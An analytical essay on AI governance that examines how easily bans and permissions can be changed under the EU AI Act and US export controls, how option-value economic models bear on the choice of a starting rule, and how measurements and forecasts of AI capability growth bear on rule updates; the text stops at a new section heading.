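# Asymmetric revisability in AI governance: when bans and permissions are not equally easy to change

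## What does it mean for a rule to be easier to change in one direction?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a list of banned practices and a list of "high-risk" uses, which are lawful only under strict requirements. The European Commission itself can amend the high-risk list but not the list of bans. In the United States, the Commerce Department can impose a ban by letter. In June 2026, one such letter led the company Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all its customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

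These arrangements differ in revisability, meaning how much time, agreement and evidence it takes to change a rule. Revisability is asymmetric when bans are easier or harder to change than permissions, or when tightening a rule (making it forbid or require more) is easier or harder than loosening it. Asymmetry matters for AI because the technology moves quickly and rule-makers have poor information about it. They will sometimes ban something harmless and sometimes permit something dangerous, and the asymmetry determines which mistake they can correct sooner.

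Legal scholars call the general problem entrenchment. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) define it broadly as making political change harder than it would otherwise be.

### Prohibitions, permissions and the ground between

A prohibition makes an act unlawful whatever precautions the actor takes. A permission makes the act lawful, often without any text that grants it. For example, nobody needs official approval to build a spam filter. A conditional permission makes the act lawful for someone who holds a licence or adopts certain safeguards. The AI Act's high-risk list, Annex III, consists of conditional permissions. A company may sell software that sorts job applications, for instance, if the software meets the Act's requirements.

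An export licence, a government's authorisation to send a controlled product or technology abroad, is also a conditional permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, requires a licence for many goods bound for supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, officials generally start from a presumption of denial if the buyer is headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, and from a presumption of approval if it is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. The same licence requirement therefore works almost as a ban for a Chinese company and almost as a permission for an American one.

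Prohibitions can contain conditions too, although the online legal guide *Chapter II* says that once one of the AI Act's bans applies, no assessment, documentation or consent makes the practice lawful. The newest bans, in force since 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. For images of identifiable people, the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers only those made without the person's explicit consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may also keep selling systems with adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. This makes the ban, in practice, a safety requirement for the maker of a general-purpose image generator.

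### Measuring how easily a rule changes

Gilbert (2017) points out in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment is relative, since a law that needs two-thirds support to change is entrenched only by comparison with one that needs a bare majority. Comparing AI rules therefore requires common measures, and four are enough: who may start a change, who must agree to it, what evidence it requires and how long it takes.

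Notifying a single company is one of the easier ways for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tighten export controls. Under the rule on supercomputers and advanced chips, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can tell an exporter that a shipment now needs a licence. No outside body has to agree, but the evidence must point to an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will reach a forbidden use. The official may give the notice orally, as long as a written one follows within two working days.

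Lawmakers can make a rule harder to change by requiring several kinds of agreement. Gilbert lists supermajorities, a second legislative chamber, the signature of an executive, a popular vote and repeated approval by the same body. Private rules need none of these. For example, an AI company can change its frontier safety policy, which is its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, without a vote in parliament.

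Evidence is the hardest of the four to measure. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compared the mechanisms for change in four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the EU and found that none specified what information would trigger a change. They gave the AI Act's high-risk list as an example, which slightly overstates the point, because there are legal tests for amending that list. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets them out, the main one being that a new entry must pose a risk at least as great as that of the existing entries. But the tests do not specify how much proof is enough, and the Commission has some discretion in applying them. Kolt and his co-authors do not treat this openness as a defect, since a rule that tries to foresee every contingency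 will miss some.

Low revisability also makes changes smaller, which is Gilbert's main point. Suppose a tax stands at 1 percent and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 percent. Under majority rule they can move it to 10. Under a unanimity rule they can move it only to about 2, because the first legislator will block anything much higher. Now suppose all three come to want a rate one point higher than before. Under unanimity they can move the tax from 2 to 3, which leaves the second and third legislators as far from their preferred rates as they were. If opinion keeps moving the same way, the law keeps changing but never catches up. Gilbert had constitutions in mind, and the model places all opinions on a single scale, which is rarely possible in AI policy. Still, if AI capabilities keep growing, one would expect steady pressure from one side, and a rule that needs broad agreement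 to change would tend to lag behind those capabilities.

### Three asymmetries

People who call a rule "flexible" or "locked in" may be referring to a difference between lists, between directions of change, or between law and fact.

The asymmetry between lists arises when bans and permissions are in separate texts with separate amendment procedures. The AI Act is the standard example. The Commission can change the high-risk list by delegated act, which lets it amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. Changing the bans in Article 5 requires new legislation. Bans can also be easier to change than permissions, as when an agency can add or drop bans but a statute guarantees certain permissions.

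A single text can make its rules easier to change in one direction than the other. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by showing comparable risk, but to remove one it must show both that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Loosening the rules therefore takes somewhat more proof than tightening them. The extreme case is a ratchet, a rule that allows other rules to change in only one direction.

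US administrative law ordinarily treats issuing and repealing a rule alike. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court read the governing statute as requiring agencies to use the same procedures to amend or repeal a rule as they used to issue it. Courts also generally apply the same scrutiny to a repeal as to a new rule, according to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. But an agency that changes a policy must consider the "serious reliance interests" of those who had counted on the old one, which can make change harder in one direction even when the procedure is the same in both. If a thousand companies have built products that depend on a permission and nobody has built anything that depends on a related ban, the permission will be harder to withdraw than the ban.

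Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that a measure that is hard to repeal should generally have been just as hard to enact, because a strict voting requirement at the start improves the measure, which offsets the risk of locking it in. This argument is about the quality of what gets enacted, so it has less force where a mistaken permission and a mistaken ban do very unequal damage, which is the usual reason for wanting asymmetry in AI rules.

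A permission can be easier to reverse in law than in fact. A legal reversal withdraws a permission or a ban, while a factual reversal undoes what people did under it. When a government lifts a ban, companies can begin the activity they had to forgo, though they have lost time and perhaps customers. Withdrawing a permission may achieve much less. If a company lawfully publishes a model's open weights (its parameters, in a form anyone can download and run), a government can outlaw further copies the next day, but the copies already on people's computers will keep working.

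Timing makes this worse. Kolt and his co-authors warn that by the time anyone properly understands an AI system's capabilities and effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare the problem to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good early, when the least is known.

Politics can also make a rule hard to change when no legal or physical barrier does, which Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. Their example is Social Security, the US public pension programme, which has no special legal protection against repeal but has created many defenders. An AI permission can gain defenders in the same way. This obstacle differs from the one open weights create, because a determined legislature can repeal a permission despite lobbying but cannot recall released weights from every computer that holds them.

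### Why a fixed list of bans is not a strict regime

Under the AI Act, officials cannot change the bans on the worst practices. This protects existing bans from repeal, but it also prevents officials from adding new ones, so the arrangement is not necessarily strict on those practices.

The new bans on sexual images show this. In its May 2026 report, the European Commission concluded that the nearest provisions of Article 5, as it then stood, did not cover AI systems that generate nude images of real people, including children. Those provisions concern systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and an image generator does not manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. The Commission could report this gap to Parliament and the Council and propose a law, but it could not close it alone. The new bans began to apply more than six months after the report, even though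 an amendment to the AI Act was already under negotiation when the report came out.

The fixed list was not holding back much demand for repeal either. The Commission's 2025 consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed further bans, and most did not ask for any to be removed. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to amend the list yet, largely because they had little experience with it. To the extent that there was pressure to change the list, it was for more bans, and the fixed list slowed those changes down.

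A regime's strictness is how much it forbids, and its revisability is how easily that can change. If only a legislature can extend a short list of bans, anything the drafters did not think of remains allowed until the legislature bans it. The drafters may have intended this, since a company planning a product will want to know that no official can ban it overnight.

### What happens to everything that is not on the list

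Adding an entry to a list tightens the law if everything unlisted is lawful, as with the prohibited practices in Article 5, and loosens it if everything unlisted is unlawful. The BIS rule on supercomputers and advanced chips works in the second way within its own scope. It forbids unlicensed exports for chip production at certain factories but excludes later steps such as testing and packaging, so adding another exclusion would weaken the rule.

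The default also determines who gains from delay. An unforeseen capability is lawful under the first default until someone adds it to the list, and unlawful under the second until someone adds an exception.

Adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list can loosen or tighten the law, depending on how the law treated that use before. Emotion recognition, software that infers people's feelings from their faces or voices, is unlawful in workplaces and schools and high-risk everywhere else. If legislators moved the workplace use from the prohibitions in Article 5 to the high-risk list in Annex III, they would loosen the law. The Commission would tighten it by adding a use that had been free of requirements.

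Some rules apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of computation usually counted in the operations used to train a model. Raising the threshold exempts developers whose models fall between the old number and the new one. Other rules have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. If lawmakers do nothing, an activity under a temporary ban becomes permitted, and an activity under a temporary exemption becomes banned again.

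### Four combinations

Here, a list is fixed if the body that runs it day to day cannot change it alone, and amendable if that body can. The list of bans and the list of permissions can each be fixed or amendable, which gives four combinations.

| | Permissions fixed | Permissions amendable |
|---|---|---|
| **Bans fixed** | Workplace emotion recognition in the EU: the ban and its exception for medical and safety uses both stand in Article 5, which only legislation can change | The AI Act's two main lists: legislation alone changes the bans, while the Commission can amend the high-risk uses |
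| **Bans amendable** | State AI laws under federal pre-emption, if it took hold: a state could repeal its own bans but could not forbid what federal law protected | US controls on goods for supercomputers and advanced chips: BIS can rewrite both the prohibition and its exclusions |

The two amendable lists in the BIS rule were amended four times between October 2023 and January 2025. Amendable bans with fixed permissions are the hardest combination to illustrate from current law. Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law, and President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks it for AI, as Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser mention in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. Within the area that pre-emption covered, a state could only loosen its AI law, which would therefore be subject to a ratchet. Congress could still withdraw the same permission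 by an ordinary statute, so a rule can be fixed for one government and amendable for another.

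## When is it better to start with a ban, and when with a permission?

A government often has to rule on a new AI capability before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Permitting the capability whenever its estimated benefits exceed its estimated harms can be a mistake if one of the choices is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both published in 1974, showed why by considering projects such as building on unspoilt land. If people will know more about the land's value in ten years, a government that waits can still build then, but one that builds now cannot restore the land. Building now therefore gives up the chance to use that later knowledge. The usual estimate leaves out this loss, so a government that relies on it will build too often, even if it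 is indifferent to risk.

People choosing whether to start with a ban or a permission usually overlook the loss of option value, where option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this error to treating the decision as a one-time calculation rather than a commitment that unfolds over time.

The starting rule that leaves more room to change course has more option value, and that rule is not always a ban. A permission that an agency can withdraw next month may have a great deal of option value, whereas a ban has none if nobody can lift it.

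### An example with two periods

Suppose a capability has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Allowing it for one period yields a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous, while banning it yields 0. Under either rule, everyone learns at the end of the first period whether the capability is dangerous. The expected value of allowing it for one period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

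| Starting rule | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission the government can withdraw | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Permission it cannot withdraw | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban it can lift | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ban it cannot lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second period, the government knows whether the capability is safe. It allows the capability in the 80 percent of cases where it is safe, gaining 10, and bans it in the rest, for an expected gain of 8. A ban that the government can lift is therefore worth 8, while a permanent permission is worth 4 and a permanent ban 0. Someone who compared only the two permanent options would choose the permission, although the liftable ban is worth twice as much. A revocable permission is worth the most, because it collects the first period's benefit and still lets the government act on what it learns.

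Real rules are rarely fully reversible or fully fixed. Let *q* be the chance that the government lifts the ban if the capability proves safe, and *r* the chance that it withdraws the permission if the capability proves dangerous. Starting with a ban is then worth 8*q*, and starting with a permission is worth 4 + 6*r*. If the two chances are equal, it is always better to start with a permission. Starting with a ban is better only when the ban is much easier to reverse than the permission. With *q* at 90 percent and *r* at 30 percent, for instance, the ban is worth 7.2 and the permission 5.8. So a government choosing a starting rule needs to know how easy each rule would be to reverse.

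The result also depends on the chance of danger. Below one in seven, even an irrevocable permission beats a ban the government can lift. At 10 percent, the permission totals 12 and the ban 9. Above 25 percent, a period of permission loses more than it gains on average, so the liftable ban beats even the revocable permission. At 30 percent, the ban totals 7 and the revocable permission 5.

The comparison also depends on how long the second period lasts. If it lasts ten times as long as the first, the liftable ban is worth 80 and the irrevocable permission only 22. The revocable permission is worth 82, still only 2 more than the ban, because starting with a liftable ban gives up only the benefits of the first period. This suggests that temporary bans sacrifice little, provided that the government learns the truth on time and acts on it.

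### When only use reveals the danger

The example assumes that people learn the truth even while the capability is banned. If they can learn it only through use, a government that starts with a ban can still lift it in the second period, but it has learned nothing that would help it decide. It lifts the ban because the average outcome is positive, and gets 2 on average. The revocable permission is still worth 10 and the irrevocable one 4, since both involve use, so even the irrevocable permission is now better than the liftable ban.

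A small trial can produce that information. Suppose the government allows the capability at a tenth of full scale, can end the trial at will, and learns from it whether the capability is dangerous. The first period is then worth 0.2 and the second 8, for a total of 8.2. This is well above the ban's 2 but below the 10 from a full-scale revocable permission, because the trial gives up most of the first period's benefit. The trial is the better choice when danger is more likely. At a 30 percent chance, it is worth 6.8 and the full-scale permission 5.

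Businesses face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy a system at once, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot and then deploy only if that looks profitable. According to research the paper cites, such options are valuable only if the later choice is real and the possible loss is limited. If a government would never be willing to end a trial, the trial is in effect an irrevocable permission on a small scale.

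*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies how people learn about harms, using a two-period model in which the chance of detecting a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses AI. If society can later stop using the technology, learning by use is a reason to adopt faster, and it can justify adoption even when the first period is likely to do more harm than good. In the example above, a revocable permission is worth granting as long as the chance of danger is below 40 percent, although the first period alone would justify it only below 25 percent.

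Gans gets different results when adoption is irreversible. A planner who expects AI to be beneficial should then adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, while a pessimistic planner may still want some adoption to learn from it. If researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory, learning doesn't require adoption, and irreversibility gives an optimistic planner a reason to delay.

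Whether to begin with a ban therefore depends partly on the type of harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, whose effects stay much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but over several years it might also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test would be unlikely to capture both effects. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

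The example leaves out that a permission tends to become harder to withdraw as people use the technology. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are apparent, companies and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Use therefore provides information but tends to lower *r*, the chance of withdrawing a dangerous permission. For open weights, *r* is close to zero from the day of release, at least if withdrawal means that people stop using the model.

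Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover early and correct easily. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice suggests that the use of an AI capability should not outpace the government's ability to reverse it. This limits how quickly permission can expand but does not require a complete ban.

### What economic models add

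In the example, the truth becomes known all at once, but Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns gradually. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a "disaster", in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. The damage grows with the technology's capability, and some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will happen.

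Under these assumptions, the best policy is to let the least harmful sectors adopt the technology first and the others as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50 percent chance that a sector using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

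Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if the disaster comes. The other is that a short delay sacrifices relatively little when output will be growing quickly far into the future. When the damage is smaller, they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

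They also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology, an assumption Gans rejects. The 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not a timetable for AI. The case for treating uses differently still holds if the numbers change. In the model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a temporary ban confined to the most harmful sectors can improve on having no regulation, even if the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risks in the best way for society.

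Companies may also know more than the government. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a company that learns privately about a technology while developing it. Development is irreversible, since people who have learnt to build something will still know how. At any level of confidence, the company wants to go further than the regulator would, for example because other people bear some of the harm. The regulator does not know what the company will learn, or how fast, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

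That rule is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on development, with no other charge below the limit. Below the limit, the company can respond freely to bad news. If the news is bad enough to make the company stop, the more cautious regulator would have wanted to stop too. The limit deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the same information would leave the company confident enough to continue but not the regulator. Without a hard limit, the regulator's losses can be unbounded, and a steady tax on development may not prevent this.

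In the worst case in their model, years pass without a disaster, the company grows more confident and continues development, and the harm then arrives at a larger scale. This complicates the advice to expand after accident-free years, because a year without an accident is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by then.

When the regulator also learns, the best worst-case rule is a limit that it raises as it becomes more confident and lowers as it becomes more worried. Raising the limit allows new development, but lowering it can only stop further development, because the company keeps what it has already built. The regulator can therefore correct a limit that is too low more fully than one that is too high, which is a reason to set the early limit with care.

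In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the same economists assume that people can learn from the passage of time as well as from development. The best worst-case rule is then a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would not later want to replace. This matters because a ban that can be lifted is of little use if the government will find reasons to keep it. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator always wants the best outcome for society, so their result does not show that a regulator under pressure from companies or voters would adjust the cap correctly.

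Time can help people make a technology safer as well as learn how dangerous it is, but how much safer depends on whether safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. In his scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the risk cap and the limit on delay.

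Gan finds that one policy, which puts safety research first and then repeats the original path of development, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. It also reduces the value of the company's services to customers by 13 percent over five years. These percentages are not measurements, because the scenario comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But they show why a pause without productive research may add little safety.

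### The case for permission by default

A government is likely to underestimate the benefits of a capability it has banned. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues that the main losses from precautionary rules are unseen, because nobody can point to the products that companies never built or the improvements they never discovered. People who would have benefited from a banned product usually do not know that they would have, so they are less likely to complain than people harmed by a permitted one.

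This objection can change the result of the example. If the true benefit of a safe capability is 20 a period instead of 10, an irrevocable permission is worth 20 and a liftable ban 16. The irrevocable permission is worth more whenever the benefit exceeds 15. A regulator that misses more than a third of the benefits could therefore choose a ban when even an irrevocable permission would have been better.

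Thierer also stresses what people learn from trial and error. Precautionary rules can forbid harmless products while missing unforeseen dangers, which people can often discover only through experience. He would make permission the default and correct problems as they appear. This is close to Gans's case for learning by use, though Thierer applies it much more widely and without a formal model.

Bans may also be harder to lift in practice than on paper. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that rules written in response to a new technology tend to protect established companies. These companies gain a lot from a rule that keeps out competitors, while each member of the public loses only a little, so the companies have more reason to lobby. Procedural requirements then discourage agencies from updating the rules. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent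 of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once.

If the chance of lifting a mistaken ban is below one half, the liftable ban in the example is worth less than the irrevocable permission. The Deloitte figures do not show that the chance is that low, because they do not measure how many of the regulations needed changing. They also cover regulations in general, so they apply as much to permissions that agencies never tighten as to bans they never lift. Companies that profit from a permission will defend it too. Political inertia is a reason to start with a permission only if it affects bans at least about as much as it affects permissions.

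Existing law still applies when a technology is permitted by default. Thierer lists lawsuits for injury, contract law, product recalls and consumer protection among the available remedies. Dickinson likewise prefers to let courts apply long-standing general principles case by case, so that legislators don't have to predict how a technology will develop. The argument is persuasive for cases like faulty billing software. Customers can show what they lost, the company can pay them back, and the threat of further claims gives it a reason to fix the software.

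### Harm that nobody can repair

The standard reply is that remedies after the fact come too late when harm is irreversible. Thierer largely accepts this and allows strict precaution when harm is, among other things, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He says autonomous weapons already qualify. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which AI capabilities qualify and how much evidence a government needs before it applies strict precaution to one.

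The example supports the reply up to a point. Suppose the harm from a dangerous capability continues through the second period even if the government withdraws permission. A revocable permission is then worth 4 instead of 10, the same as an irrevocable one, because revoking it no longer prevents any damage. A ban that can be lifted is still worth 8 if people can learn the truth while the ban is in force.

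Compensation cannot close this gap if the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out that a company with limited liability does not face the full cost of its worst outcomes, and they cite the history of financial crises as evidence that liability alone is inadequate. In their model, payments after the fact reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that a tax on damage would be credible. By the time the government collected it, every company able to stop using the technology would already have done so, and the tax would no longer change anyone's behaviour.

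But irreversible harm alone is not enough to justify a ban. If only use reveals the danger, the liftable ban is worth 2 and the permission 4, even with lasting harm, because the ban postpones the risk without reducing it. If the possible loss were large enough to give permission a negative expected value, the government should refuse permission, but because of the size of the risk, not the option value of waiting.

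A trial is again the better choice here, as long as its harm shrinks in proportion to its scale. At a tenth of full scale, with harm that continues into the second period, a trial is worth 7.6. Some dangers do not shrink with scale. If an AI system could help a single user make a dangerous pathogen, a trial with a hundred users might do as much damage as a general release. A trial that risked the full, lasting harm would be worth −3.2, which is worse than a permanent ban. The case for starting with a ban is strongest for such capabilities, especially if researchers can study them safely in the laboratory.

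The 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 shows how hard it is to judge such decisions afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. What people learned is evidence for learning by use, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence than it appears, because a permission can turn out well even when a ban was the better choice. In the original example, an irrevocable permission turns out well four times out of five, yet the ban was worth twice as much when the government had to choose.

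## How fast and how predictably do AI capabilities change?

AI capabilities rarely fit the two-period example, which assumed that a capability stays the same until a known date, when everyone learns the truth about it. Capabilities can improve quickly, surprise forecasters, or go unnoticed until after release, and each of these weakens a different kind of rule.

Fast progress is mainly a problem for rules that contain a fixed number or name a particular technique. For example, a compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models if developers learn to get the same capability with less compute. If progress is steady, drafters can write a schedule of updates into the rule.

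A schedule does not help with capabilities that nobody forecast. Unforeseen capabilities are most damaging to closed lists like the AI Act's bans, which cover only what their drafters imagined.

Late discovery means that a model already had a capability or tendency, but people noticed it only after release or in outside testing. Late discovery undermines rules that rely on a developer's tests before release, because a dangerous model can pass them. It also raises the risk of granting permissions that nobody can reverse in practice, such as permission to publish open weights.

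### How quickly measured abilities grow

The best-known measure of speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure by timing people on software and research tasks and giving the same tasks to models. In early 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and this horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

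The newest models are hard to measure this way because they can do most of the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, the latest models failed few of them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR then estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered Opus 4.6. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might therefore be a statistical artefact.

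Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a constant doubling time does not mean that AI is improving at a constant rate.

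In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

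*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower kind of judgment, the choice of experiments in AI research. The tested model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

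The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The tasks have a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, but four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

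The table shows how much each quantity would grow during a rule change that took six months or two years, if its doubling time stayed constant.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in choosing experiments since December 2025 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| METR time horizon, recent estimate | 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
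| METR time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| Final score in choosing experiments (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 14.6 months | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |

The EU took more than six months to go from the Commission's report on AI-generated sexual images to a ban in force. Starting from the same level, a capability that doubles every four months would be about six times as high after two years as one that doubles every seven months, so drafters who write a schedule of updates into a rule could be badly wrong even if growth stayed exponential.

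### Has progress accelerated?

A METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

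Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

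Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

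These findings are compatible if AI is improving faster on tasks with a clear right answer than on messier work. In that case, the best measure for a rule depends on the harm the rule addresses. For hacking, the benchmark trend is probably more relevant, because a break-in either works or fails and developers can train a model on that result. A rule about the replacement of office workers might take effect years too early if it were based on benchmark scores.

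### Forecasts that missed in both directions

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By 5 March, after the time horizon of Opus 4.6 had been estimated, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75 percent. A few weeks after that first check, the group found that progress was faster than it had expected, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date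 for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's dates only slightly.

The largest revision came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model.

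METR's study was the main reason for this revision, so the new forecast doesn't independently confirm the acceleration, and the group may have to revise it again. But the revision shows how quickly a schedule based on forecasts can go wrong. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds that this kind of AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A legislature that had relied on his forecast to schedule a review for the end of 2028 would have learned in November that the whole group expected the milestone at least a year before the review.

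Forecasters had at least named this milestone in advance, so a legislature could write it into a rule. Writing a rule for an ability that nobody has thought of is harder, and researchers have disagreed about how often such abilities appear.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

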